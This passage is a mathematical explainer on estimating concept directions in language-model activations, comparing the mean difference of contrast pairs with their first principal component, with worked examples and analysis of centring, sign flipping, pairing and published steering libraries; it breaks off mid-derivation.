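# The first principal component of paired activation differences as an estimate of a concept direction

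## Two ways to turn activation pairs into a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector that represents a human-understandable concept, such as honesty or gender, inside a neural network. To find one in a language model, researchers usually run the model on pairs of inputs that differ in the concept and subtract one internal state from the other. This gives a difference vector for each pair, and the researchers must then reduce these vectors to a single direction. They can average the vectors or take the first principal component, which is the line along which the vectors vary most. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers on reading and altering the internal states of language models in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They describe the average as popular and the principal component as common.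 The two methods sometimes produce nearly the same vector from the same data, but they can also produce different ones.

### Activations, directions and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it has a vector for each token, called an activation vector or activation, typically with thousands of coordinates. Researchers commonly read activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Wehner and colleagues liken the residual stream to the intermediate memory of a program. Each activation belongs to a particular layer and token position, so subtracting one activation from another makes sense only if they come from the same layer and corresponding positions.

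The idea that a concept might be a direction comes from word embeddings, which predate large language models and assign one fixed vector to each word. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) begins with the usual example, that the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". If changing a word's gender shifts its vector in about the same way whatever the word, that shift is a direction for gender. Early work on language models applied this assumption to activations. It is still an assumption, because a model might represent some concepts on curved surfaces instead, and a procedure designed to return one vector would do so even then.

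Finding the displacement for a concept like honesty requires contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs meant to differ only in that concept. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) built theirs from true statements. They placed each statement after two prompts, one instructing the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other a dishonest person. The honest version is the positive member of the pair, and the dishonest version is the negative one. The orientation label specifies which is which.

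Subtraction removes much of what the two inputs share, here the content of the statement, but not everything unrelated to honesty. The model may process the same sentence somewhat differently after the two instructions in ways that depend on topic, length or wording, which adds nuisance variation to the differences. The wording of the instructions also differs ("an honest" against "a dishonest"), and averaging over pairs cannot remove this difference because it is the same in every pair.

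A concept direction has two main uses. One is detection, which uses the dot product of a new activation with the direction as a score for how strongly the text expresses the concept. Zou and colleagues used their honesty direction to distinguish held-out examples with honest instructions from those with dishonest instructions, with over 90% accuracy. They also built a simple lie detector that sums the negated honesty scores over the middle 20 layers at each token.

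Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it generates text. After researchers subtracted the honesty vector, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain said the highest mountain was in the United States. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, steering with such a vector raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

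The vector's length matters for steering, because it sets how far steering shifts the activations, but not for detection by ranking, because doubling the vector doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. The sign matters for both uses. With the wrong sign, the lie detector would flag honest text, and steering meant to make the model honest would make it lie.

### The mean difference and the first principal component

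Write aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ for the activations of the positive and negative members of pair i, and let there be n pairs. The difference vector is

dᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻

and the mean difference is

m = (1/n) Σ dᵢ.

The subtraction must follow the same order for every pair. The Alignment Forum post *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, for example, uses pairs of scenarios and always subtracts the less preferable from the more preferable. Rearranging the sum shows that m is also the average of all positive activations minus the average of all negative ones, so *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) defines the recipe without pairs, on two sets of examples that may differ in size. The recipe still needs labels to separate the positive examples from the negative ones. In steering work, the mean difference is often the whole method. *Representation Tuning* (2024) describes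 running inputs with and without a behaviour through the model, averaging the differences and adding the result back, and calls it remarkable that something so simple works.

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from any set of vectors x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄. Its ordinary form begins with centring, which means subtracting x̄ from every vector. The centred vectors have the covariance matrix

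C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

and the variance of the set along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, the form that *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019) also uses. The first principal component, or PC1, is the unit vector that makes this quantity largest:

PC1 = the v with ‖v‖ = 1 that maximises vᵀCv.

PC1 is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. Replacing v by −v leaves vᵀCv unchanged, so PC1 determines a line through the origin but not which way along it is positive.

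In a two-dimensional toy example of both methods, honesty moves an activation along the first coordinate, and everything related to the sentence's subject moves it along the second. Before PCA, random flipping multiplies each difference vector by +1 or −1, chosen at random.

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference | Random sign | Vector for PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 7) | (2, 6) | (3, 1) | −1 | (−3, −1) |
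| 2 | (6, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, −1) | +1 | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (9, 5) | (4, 4) | (5, 1) | +1 | (5, 1) |
| 4 | (8, 1) | (3, 2) | (5, −1) | −1 | (−5, 1) |

The differences average to (4, 0). The four flipped vectors average to (0, 0), with two to the left of the origin and two to the right. Their variance is 17 along the first axis, 9 along a diagonal at 45 degrees and 1 along the second axis, so PC1 is the first axis, written as either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Both recipes give the same line, but the mean difference points towards honesty and has length 4, which is how far an average pair moves along the axis, whereas PC1 always has length 1 and could point either way. Concept strength, the distance a pair moves along the concept direction, is 3 in the first two pairs and 5 in the others. The flips matter because without them, centring would subtract (4, 0) and leave four remainders that vary equally in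 every direction.

### The gender direction in word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues took principal components of pair differences well before anyone applied the method to large language models. They needed a gender direction to measure and then remove gender stereotypes in a 300-dimensional word embedding trained on Google News text. A single pair of words gave an unreliable direction because words have other senses ("man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" is also a verb), different pairs carry different biases, and finite word counts add noise.

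To test the pairs against human judgement, the researchers asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, then classified each word by which member of a pair was closer to it. Accuracy was 92% with "she" and "he" but only 75% with "Mary" and "John".

So they combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, mother–father and Mary–John, scaled each difference vector to unit length and computed the principal components. The first component explained most of the variance. For comparison, they drew ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. In the random sets, the share of variance declined gradually from the first component onward. This is good evidence that the ten differences shared an axis. They hypothesized that this axis was gender and used it to remove the gender component from words such as "nurse" that ought to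 be neutral.

Their formal algorithm differs in a detail from textbook PCA on difference vectors. It centres within each pair: from each of the two words it subtracts the midpoint between them. For a pair with difference d this leaves the two vectors d/2 and −d/2, so every difference enters once with each sign. Summed over the pairs, the matrix is

¼ Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

which is proportional to the second-moment matrix of the differences, the average of each vector times its own transpose. Nowhere does the algorithm subtract the average difference, and it makes no odds which word of a pair comes first.

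The researchers knew which word in each pair was female, so they could have averaged the differences. PCA also appealed to them because it supplies a second and third component if one is not enough, and they wrote their method for a gender subspace of any number of dimensions. Most later work on language models keeps a single direction, so it does not benefit from the extra components.

### Linear Artificial Tomography, step by step

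Zou and colleagues applied PC1 of paired differences to language models and called the method Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with neuroimaging. They cite the word-embedding work as early evidence that learned representations have meaningful structure. Their procedure begins with a prompt template. For a concept such as truthfulness, the template presents a text, asks the model to consider how much of the concept the text contains, and stops just before the model would state the amount. For a function, their term for a process the model carries out, such as being honest or seeking power, the template has two versions, one that asks for the behaviour and one that serves as a reference. The honest and dishonest instructions above are function prompts. On a dataset of more and less pleasant scenarios, accuracy was much lower when the scenarios were fed in without the template.

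The next choice is which token to take the activation from. For concepts, the default is the last token of the template, immediately before the model's prediction, because by then the model should have gathered the information it needs to answer. For functions, the method uses an activation from every token of the response, on the assumption that a model must engage in honesty or dishonesty each time it predicts a token. A twenty-token statement can therefore supply twenty difference vectors, though they are hardly independent.

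The next step is to pair the activations. For functions the pairing is automatic, because the same partial response occurs under both prompts. For concepts, the researcher has to choose which examples to pair. "Representation Engineering" describes pairing one positive example with one negative example as best, but reports that random pairs of unlabelled examples also work. It typically uses between 5 and 128 pairs, far fewer than the thousands of coordinates in an activation. One of its truthfulness experiments used five model-generated examples to extract the direction and five more to choose the layer and the sign. Using that direction to judge truthfulness gave 69.8% accuracy on TruthfulQA for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat model, compared with 29.9% for the standard method of scoring the model's answers by their probability.

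The principal-component method subtracts the activations within each pair and then normalises the difference, which most naturally means dividing it by its length. Every pair then has the same weight, however far apart its two activations were. This discards the strength of each pair's contrast, which the plain mean difference keeps, but it prevents a single very long difference vector from dominating the variance.

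The treatment of signs is easy to overlook and turns out to be important. In the main text the inputs to PCA for functions are

(−1)ⁱ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

so that the subtraction runs from positive to negative in one pair and from negative to positive in the next. In the appendix the authors instead describe shuffling the pairs before they subtract. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* gives the same recipe with an independent random sign for each pair, as in the toy case. The stated reason is empirical: Zou and colleagues observed that shuffling increases the variance captured by the principal components, and they expected it to help the direction generalise. They attach no figure to the observation. Captured variance is in any case a weak criterion, because a component can account for a large share of the variance in a set of differences without having anything to do with the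 concept.

LAT's reading vector is PC1 of the resulting set. Because the sign of PC1 is arbitrary, LAT scores the training examples with it and uses their labels to decide which end is positive. To classify a new text, LAT takes its activation at the same token position, normalises it with parameters saved from the PCA step and computes the dot product with the reading vector. If the task is to choose among several answers, it compares their scores. panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), which its programmer adapted from the code that accompanies the LAT paper, shows how this normalisation can be implemented. The program subtracts the mean of the training vectors before fitting the PCA, saves that mean and subtracts it from each new activation. This version of LAT therefore uses centred PCA, unlike the word-embedding algorithm.

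The mean difference is simpler than PC1, but Zou and colleagues class it as a supervised method and PCA as an unsupervised one. They prefer unlabelled data where they can have it, because labels carry the biases of the people who wrote them, and because nobody could label a concept that a model represents better than humans do. These reasons matter for a pile of unsorted scenarios, but much less for the honesty pairs. Whoever writes the two instructions already knows which is the honest one, so labelling the orientation takes no extra work. Even LAT needs a few labels at the end to fix the sign.

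The choice would hardly matter if all difference vectors lay along one line and the signs were mixed before PCA. But even ten carefully chosen gender pairs had differences that were visibly not parallel. The two methods can also give very different directions. In *Two bugs in repeng*, the blogger bamdad describes using repeng, a software package for making steering vectors, on pairs that all shared the same positive prompt. The package's PCA option returned a direction almost unrelated to the concept, although the mean of the same differences was the concept vector that the user wanted. When do the mean difference and PC1 give the same direction, and which is the better estimate when they do not?

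## What centring, flipping and pairing do to the mean

Ordinary PCA first subtracts the average of the difference vectors, which contains whatever all the pairs have in common. Whether PC1 agrees with the mean difference therefore depends largely on how the researcher processes the vectors before PCA. A simple statistical model gives the exact effect of each step.

### A model of one difference vector

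Write the difference vector of a pair as

d = a v + e

where v is the concept direction, with length 1, a is the concept strength of that pair, and e is its nuisance variation. Assume that e averages to zero over pairs, is uncorrelated with a, and has covariance matrix S, which records how much the nuisance varies in each direction. Writing E for the average over all possible pairs, the mean difference of a large sample tends to

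E[d] = E[a] v.

This holds for any S. With n pairs, the nuisance remaining in the mean has covariance S/n, so quadrupling the number of pairs halves its standard deviation.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the nuisance averages to zero. If the wording of the prompts adds the same vector b to every difference, as in the honesty pairs, the mean tends to E[a] v + b. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, Theia Vogel guarded against this when making a vector for being high on psychedelic drugs. Vogel used "sober from psychedelic drugs" as the negative prompt because plain "sober" would have mixed alcohol into the vector.

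### Centring removes the shift and flipping restores it

Applied to differences that all run from positive to negative, ordinary centred PCA works on the covariance matrix

Cov(d) = Var(a) vvᵀ + S.

Centring removes the average strength E[a] from the matrix. If the concept moves every pair by the same amount, Var(a) is zero and the concept contributes nothing to the matrix, however large the shift. If the standard deviation of the strength is 30% of its average, the concept's term is about 8% of its size without centring.

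Random flipping gets round this. Multiplying d by −1 leaves ddᵀ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, so flips have no effect on the second-moment matrix:

E[ddᵀ] = E[a²] vvᵀ + S, where E[a²] = Var(a) + E[a]².

When exactly half the vectors have the opposite sign, the shifts cancel in the average. Centring then removes none of the concept's shift, and the whole of E[a²] stays in the matrix. More generally, if each vector has probability p of a flip, the average is (1 − 2p) E[a] v, and subtracting it leaves

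[Var(a) + 4p(1 − p) E[a]²] vvᵀ + S.

The factor 4p(1 − p) is the share of the shift's contribution that remains after centring. It is 0 with no flips, 0.36 when a tenth of the vectors are flipped, 0.75 when a quarter are and 1 when half are, so even a fairly uneven split can keep most of the contribution.

Flipping signs at random is riskier with few pairs. With n independent coin flips, the expected share is 1 − 1/n, which is 80% for five pairs, the smallest number Zou and colleagues typically use. All five coins land the same way one time in sixteen, and centring then removes the shift entirely. Alternating the signs, as in their formula for functions, avoids this risk.

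The four differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2) and (3, −2) illustrate the whole effect. The concept lies on the first axis, so all four have the same concept strength. Their mean is (3, 0).

| Treatment before finding PC1 | Average subtracted | Spread along axis 1 | Spread along axis 2 | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips, centring | (3, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | (0, 1) |
| Second and fourth flipped, centring | (0, 1.5) | 9 | 0.25 | (1, 0) |
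| First flipped, centring | (1.5, −0.5) | 6.75 | 2.25 | 9° from axis 1 |
| No centring, any flips | none | 9 | 2.5 | (1, 0) |

Centring without flips makes PC1 perpendicular to the concept direction, but flipping just one difference out of four brings it within 9 degrees. With alternating signs, centring also happens to remove most of the nuisance, because the second coordinates of the flipped vectors no longer cancel. Another ordering of the same pairs would leave more of the nuisance, but any even split of signs gives a PC1 of (1, 0) here.

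The table also shows why shuffling the order within pairs raises the variance captured by the principal components, which Zou and colleagues observed but did not explain. Here the variance along PC1 rises from 2.5 to 9. The extra variance is the squared average shift, which centring removed before shuffling. This is a good reason to flip, but it has little to do with the better generalisation for which they recommended shuffling.

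Centring without flips can still help because it removes a constant artefact b, such as the wording of the instructions, along with the average shift, whereas flipping restores both. If the concept's strength varies a great deal from pair to pair and the artefact does not, centred PC1 could recover v more cleanly than the mean does. But the direction must then come entirely from variation in strength, which may be small because designers of contrast pairs usually try to make every pair a strong example.

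### Two least-squares problems

Both estimates are solutions to a fitting problem, and the problems differ in one respect. The mean difference is the vector w that minimises

Σ ‖dᵢ − w‖²

so it describes every pair by the same vector, with a coefficient of one. Uncentred PC1 is the unit vector u in the minimum of

Σ ‖dᵢ − cᵢu‖²

where each pair has its own coefficient cᵢ. For a given u the best coefficient is the projection cᵢ = dᵢ·u, which leaves an error of

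Σ ‖dᵢ‖² − Σ (dᵢ·u)².

The first sum does not depend on u, so the error is smallest when u maximises the sum of squared projections. This u is the leading eigenvector of the second-moment matrix.

The honesty pairs in the earlier toy example had differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (5, 1) and (5, −1). If we approximate all four by their mean, (4, 0), the total squared error is 8. If we instead give each difference its own coefficient along the first axis (3, 3, 5 and 5), the error falls to 4, but the direction stays the same.

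It can change the direction in other data, and the eigenvector equation shows how. PC1 satisfies

u ∝ Σ (dᵢ·u) dᵢ

which makes it a weighted sum of the difference vectors, with each pair's projection on PC1 as its weight. In the mean all the weights are equal. PC1 therefore leans towards pairs with long projections, whether those come from a strong concept or a strong nuisance. A pair that points the opposite way has a negative weight, which turns it round, so it supports the line instead of cancelling part of it.

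More pairs reduce the nuisance left in the mean but do not remove the nuisance's influence on PC1. As pairs are added, the second-moment matrix converges to E[a²] vvᵀ + S, which still contains the nuisance term S. If the nuisance is equally strong in every direction, the leading eigenvector is still v. If it is stronger in some directions and v is not an eigenvector of S, PC1 tilts away from v even with infinitely many pairs.

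Centred PCA of unflipped differences fits each difference dᵢ by w + cᵢu. The best w is the mean difference, and PC1 is the direction u that best fits the residuals left after subtracting it. Comparing this PC1 with the mean difference therefore compares the main direction of the residuals with the mean that was removed, so a poor score for PC1 is little evidence about PCA with balanced signs.

### What the software computes

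Researchers often say only that they applied PCA to the differences, and software packages implement this in different ways. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe two variants in EasySteer, a library for steering language models.

Their "Center PCA" is the within-pair centring that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender in word embeddings, so it gives the uncentred PC1 of the differences. The pooled vectors average exactly to zero, so a library routine that centres them again changes nothing. Random flipping is meant to achieve the same thing, but its result depends on which signs are drawn.

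"Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to the positive-minus-negative differences, and Xu and colleagues' formula for it contains no flips. Ordinary PCA centres the data, which removes the average shift and leaves the matrix Var(a) vvᵀ + S. If the PCA routine skipped centring, Diff PCA would return the same line as Center PCA, and offering both would be redundant. The names are misleading, because Center PCA is the variant that keeps the average shift.

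Xu and colleagues set the sign of PC1 by projecting all the activations onto it and flipping it if the negatives score higher on average. The difference between the two averages equals m·v, where v is now the estimated direction, so the rule makes PC1 point to the same side as the mean difference. When centring has left PC1 at right angles to the mean difference, as in the first row of the table, m·v is zero and the rule cannot determine the sign.

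In their tests on TruthfulQA, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a PCA vector raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.55% to 62.67%, compared with 56.79% for the mean difference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the mean difference did slightly better, at 60.10% against 59.24%. The Llama result favours PCA, but the results list only one method called PCA and don't specify which variant it is. Under the model above, the two variants should give quite different vectors.

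vgel's recipe for repeng is to run matched prompts through the model, subtract the negative activations from the positive ones, and apply single-component PCA to the differences, with no flipping step. bamdad found that the package's pca_diff option fits an ordinary PCA, which centres the differences, and worked out why it failed when every pair had the same positive prompt. If h⁺ is the fixed positive activation, every difference is h⁺ − hᵢ⁻. Subtracting the average difference removes h⁺ and leaves only the variation among the negatives, with its sign reversed. At every layer, the resulting PC1 had an absolute cosine similarity of 1.000 with the PC1 of the negatives alone.

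It was also unstable. When bamdad computed it separately on two halves of the data, the results had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, against about 0.98 for the mean difference. The bug report covers only pairs with a constant positive, whereas vgel's own pairs place the same unfinished statement after both instructions, using about 300 facts cut off at many different points. Concept strength probably varies a good deal between a statement cut after one word and one cut near its end, which would leave a sizeable Var(a) for centred PCA to find. vgel's happiness and honesty vectors did change Mistral-7B's answers in the intended way, so the procedure works for some concepts without using the average shift.

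bamdad also noticed that identical inputs gave different vectors on different runs, because the package calls a randomised solver without fixing its seed. For strong concepts this hardly mattered, but for weak or abstract ones the similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. Randomised solvers are least accurate when the leading eigenvalues are close together. Discarding the average shift makes that more likely when the concept is what sets the first component apart.

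Vogel acknowledges in the *repeng* documentation (2024) that some of the package's code comes from the repository that Zou and colleagues released. The adaptation of that repository in panda-guard suggests how a flipping step could be left out when code is reused. Its PCA class centres the vectors but doesn't flip any of them before the fit, so the caller has to do any flipping beforehand. If the caller passes in consistently ordered differences, centring removes the average shift without raising an error. A separate class in the same file computes the difference between the positive and negative averages, using the labels, and doesn't have this problem.

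Changes to IBM's *Activation Steering* (2024) suggest that these details affect published results. The library accompanies a paper on making models refuse requests selectively. Its change notes record a fix in July 2025 to a bug in "PCA_centering". A month later IBM added a method called "pca_pairwise" and made it the default, recommending it for results closer to those in the paper. Users who had installed the library earlier and chosen PCA may have computed a different direction from the paper's.

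### Matched and random pairs

Pairing matters to PCA because it determines S. Suppose that each activation contains a contribution from its context, such as the topic of the sentence, with covariance K, and a remainder peculiar to that run of the model, with covariance N. The two members of a matched pair share their context, which cancels in the subtraction, while the two remainders are independent and their variances add. For a random pair the contexts are independent too:

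matched pairs: S = 2N
random pairs: S = 2K + 2N.

Real pairs are rarely matched so completely. If the two members of a pair have correlation r along some direction and each has variance σ² there, their difference has variance 2(1 − r)σ². When r = 0.9, this is a tenth of the variance under random pairing.

The mean difference does not depend on the pairing, because it equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one. In the toy honesty example, the honest activations were (5, 7), (6, 2), (9, 5) and (8, 1), and the dishonest ones were (2, 6), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (3, 2). If we swap the partners of the first and fourth pairs, and those of the second and third, the differences become (2, 5), (2, −2), (6, 2) and (6, −5), and their mean is still (4, 0). But uncentred PC1, which lay exactly along the first axis under the original pairing, is now 24 degrees away from that axis,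 even though the eight activations are the same.

For a fixed set of examples, the mean is the same however they are paired. Matched examples still help the mean by ensuring that the positive and negative sets cover the same topics in the same proportions.

Taking pairs at random from one unlabelled pool removes the benefit of pairing from PCA altogether. If x and y are independent activations from a pool with covariance T, then

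Cov(x − y) = Cov(x) + Cov(y) = 2T.

In a finite set, the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ over every ordered pair, including each example with itself, is exactly twice the covariance matrix of the raw activations. Doubling a matrix does not change its eigenvectors, so the differences have the same PC1 as the raw activations, apart from sampling error. Flipping does not change this, because the average difference is already zero.

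Using labels recovers part of the concept's contribution. Let half the pool be positive and half negative, let δ be the positive average minus the negative average, and let W be the covariance within each class. Then the pool's covariance is T = W + ¼ δδᵀ. The three ways of pairing at random compare as follows.

| Random pairs | Matrix for PCA |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled, centred or not | 2W + ½ δδᵀ |
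| One positive with one negative, half flipped | 2W + δδᵀ |
| One positive with one negative, unflipped and centred | 2W |

The concept's term is half as large for unlabelled pairs because half of them contain two examples of the same class and contribute only nuisance. In the last row, centring removes the term completely. None of the three removes the shared context from W.

Zou and colleagues report that PCA of differences gave better directions than PCA without pairing, particularly when the two inputs were alike in everything but the concept. The identity supports that qualification, since subtraction can improve the direction only when the pairs are matched or labelled. Zou and colleagues also report that unlabelled random pairs can work. In that case the concept must already be a leading source of variation in the raw activations, and the prompt template they used may well make it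 one. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes contrastive approaches such as PCA as needing pairs of positive and negative examples. PCA will run on any pairs, but without labels or matching its result is no longer a contrast.

### Scaling each difference to unit length

LAT normalises the differences before PCA, a step not yet included in the model. Without scaling, a difference twice as long as the others counts twice as much in the mean and four times as much in the second-moment matrix. Scaling removes this imbalance, but it also gives more weight to pairs in which the concept barely changed the activations, because a short difference made almost entirely of nuisance is scaled to the same length as the others.

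Scaling also changes the meaning of concept strength. If the nuisance is at right angles to v, a pair's coefficient along v becomes

a / √(a² + ‖e‖²)

which depends on how clean the contrast was as well as how strong. In the worked example every pair had a strength of 3. After scaling, the pairs with a nuisance of ±1 have a coefficient of 0.95 and those with ±2 have 0.83. Scaling does not rescue centred PCA from the loss of the shift. The variance of these coefficients is only 0.003, compared with 0.20 along the nuisance axis, so without flips PC1 is still (0, 1).

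One method scales the differences as LAT does but then adds them up instead of applying PCA. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, call it the Sum of Activation-base Normalized Differences, or SAND. They derive it by treating the scaled differences x as draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere, with density proportional to exp(κ μᵀx). Here μ is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the draws cluster around it. For a sample, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on μ is

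κ μᵀ Σ xᵢ

and the unit vector that maximises it points along the sum of the xᵢ. Replacing μᵀx in the density with its square gives the Watson distribution, which statisticians use for lines that have no positive end. For κ > 0 its maximum-likelihood direction is the uncentred PC1 of the same scaled vectors. Choosing between the sum and PC1 thus amounts to deciding whether the data are arrows or undirected lines.

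Nguyen and Leng also tried a second version of SAND, which measures each difference's length after a linear transformation based on the model's token embeddings. They compared both versions with the mean difference and with PCA, using six question-and-answer pairs for truthfulness and between 20 and 1,000 pairs for utility. Both versions of SAND and the plain mean gave similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers, while PCA gave a noticeably different one. SAND scales the differences and the plain mean does not, so scaling can explain little of the gap between the mean and PCA in these data, and most of the gap must come from the PCA step.

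A footnote in their paper provides a small check on the algebra of flipping. In each of 15 trials, they shuffled the order of the correct and incorrect answers in the six truthfulness pairs. SAND's direction stayed exactly the same, because SAND uses the labels to restore the order, but the principal components changed slightly. The components from uncentred PCA would not have changed at all, so centring is the likely cause. With six random signs, centring removes a sixth of the shift's contribution on average, but the amount varies between trials.

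SAND did somewhat better than LAT, which uses PCA, at judging answers. On TruthfulQA it scored 59.7%, 56.2% and 71.1% for the three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, against 58.2%, 54.2% and 69.8% for LAT. On four of five other question-answering benchmarks, the average gain ranged from 0.3 points on CommonsenseQA to 5.0 on OpenBookQA. For the fifth benchmark, RACE, Nguyen and Leng report results only for the smallest model, which gained 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.2. The LAT figures come from Zou and colleagues' original experiments, although Nguyen and Leng reran these and left out two cases that they could not reproduce closely. The tables omit the unscaled mean, so they do not show whether scaling improved on it.

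The methods differed more in steering. Nguyen and Leng built directions from male to female, from lowercase to uppercase and from French to Spanish, and added each to the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B on 15 inputs that the model would normally continue with "king". SAND's gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king", and its uppercase vector did the same for "King". PCA's gender and uppercase vectors had the opposite effects. This looks like a sign error, which a labelled example or two would correct, so it is weak evidence that PCA had found the wrong line. The language vector gives stronger evidence. It should have changed neither comparison, and SAND's barely did, but PCA's made "King" more likely, an effect that reversing the sign would not obviously remove.

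## What is lost and gained by ignoring which member of a pair is positive

In Nguyen and Leng's steering test, PCA's gender vector pushed the model away from "queen" when it should have pushed towards it. PC1 can always have the wrong sign, because reversing a pair leaves the second-moment matrix unchanged. Reversing every pair would flip the mean difference but leave PC1 the same.

A few labelled examples can usually recover the sign. Ignoring the orientation labels also makes PC1 a noisier estimate than the mean difference, and correcting the sign does not reduce this noise. But because PC1 ignores the labels, errors in them do not change the line it finds.

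### Restoring the sign

The number of labels that LAT uses to set the sign varies. In one TruthfulQA setting, Zou and colleagues extracted the direction from 50 questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and used 25 more to choose both the sign and the layer. In another, they used the same six question-and-answer examples to extract the direction and make both choices.

A simple model shows how many labels are enough. Let each labelled pair cast one vote for the sign that gives its positive member the higher score. Let A be the pairwise accuracy of PC1, meaning the share of pairs that it would order correctly if its sign were right. With an odd number k of independent votes, the majority picks the wrong sign with probability

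Σ C(k, j) (1 − A)ʲ Aᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j > k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j pairs out of k.

| Pairwise accuracy | Wrong sign with 5 pairs | Wrong sign with 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 15% |
| 72.5% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.9% | under 0.001% |

The middle row uses the accuracy that Zou and colleagues report for LAT on scenarios ranked by how much power they involve. That was the lowest accuracy among five concepts, and the highest was 92.6%, for the probability of events. Five labelled pairs are therefore plenty for a concept that PC1 captures well, but at 60% accuracy it takes about 130 to bring the risk of choosing the wrong sign below 1%.

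The repeated trials on TruthfulQA suggest that a few labels were enough to choose the right sign. With the ARC questions, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 49.6% over 15 trials, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A single trial with the wrong sign, scoring perhaps 20%, would have raised the standard deviation to about 8 points. Choosing the layer from so few labels lowered accuracy more. With the six examples, the same model scored 54.2% at the layer chosen using them and 64.2% at the layer that turned out best.

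EasySteer (Xu and colleagues) compares average projections instead of counting votes, so it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. If the projected differences are normally distributed and each pair has a 60% chance of being ordered correctly, this method gives the wrong sign 29% of the time with 5 pairs and 10% of the time with 25, which is slightly better than voting.

Choosing PC1's sign by that rule amounts to taking its dot product with the mean difference. A researcher who applies the rule to the whole training set has in effect already computed the mean difference, which has the right sign and a meaningful length. Computing PC1 as well is worthwhile only if its line is a better estimate of the concept direction. The case for PC1 is stronger when only a few pairs are labelled, because the researcher can use all the pairs to find the line and needs the labelled ones only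 to choose its sign.

Template prompts label every pair, so there is no reason to fix the sign with only five of them.

### One sign for every layer

Researchers who use several layers compute a separate PC1 at each, and each PC1 has an arbitrary sign. The lie detector that Zou and colleagues built adds up scores from 20 layers. Suppose a dishonest token scores 1 at every layer when the signs are correct, so the total is 20. If five layers have the wrong sign, the total is 10, and if ten do, it is 0. If the signs are random, the total has an average size of 3.5 and is as likely to be negative as positive. Independent noise in the layers' scores adds noise of the same typical size to the total whatever the signs.

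If each layer has probability w of a wrong sign, the average total shrinks by the factor 1 − 2w. Setting each sign by a majority of 25 votes, each 60% accurate, would keep about 70% of the total, while 5 such votes would keep about 37%. The same labelled examples usually set the sign at every layer, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. An unlucky set of examples could reverse most of the layers together, and the detector would then flag honest text with high confidence.

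Steering has the same problem because a vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream and reaches the next. If neighbouring layers represent the concept in similar directions, a vector added with the wrong sign at one layer largely cancels a vector added with the right sign at the other. The model's output might then barely change, and a researcher could take that as evidence that the direction has no causal role.

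Zou and colleagues also tested contrast vectors, which avoid this. The method runs the current input under a positive and a negative prompt and adds a multiple of the difference in activations at every third layer over much of the network, so the prompts fix the sign at each of these layers. Contrast vectors raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0% on the two smaller LLaMA-2-Chat models, 12 to 14 points higher than with the PC1 vectors. But they also adapt to each input, so consistent signs may explain little of the gain.

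The safest way to choose PC1's sign is to take its dot product with the mean difference at each layer. An alternative that would need fewer labels is to align each layer's PC1 with the previous layer's, since both are directions in the same residual stream, and then pool all the labels to choose one overall sign. This would fail wherever the direction turned sharply between two layers.

### The cost in precision

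Even with the right sign, PC1 is a noisier estimate than the mean when the labels are correct. The size of the gap is easiest to calculate if every pair has the same concept strength a and the nuisance is isotropic, which means that it has the same variance σ² in every direction. Let D be the number of coordinates in an activation and n the number of pairs, and from here on write

g = D/n and r = a²/σ².

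Here g is the number of coordinates per pair, and r measures the squared shift along the concept direction relative to the noise variance in a single coordinate.

Averaging n difference vectors leaves noise with variance σ²/n in each coordinate. Over all D coordinates, the expected squared length of this noise is gσ², nearly all of it at right angles to the concept direction v. The squared cosine of the angle between the mean difference and v is therefore about

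r / (r + g).

It equals 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a direction unrelated to the concept. More pairs reduce g, so they always improve the mean.

For PC1, the corresponding result comes from work on the spiked covariance model, in which data vary strongly along one direction and equally in all the others. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, writes each observation as a fixed vector times a random number with mean zero, plus Gaussian noise. Difference vectors with random flips fit this description, with the random sign as the number. In the limit of large D and n, his formula becomes

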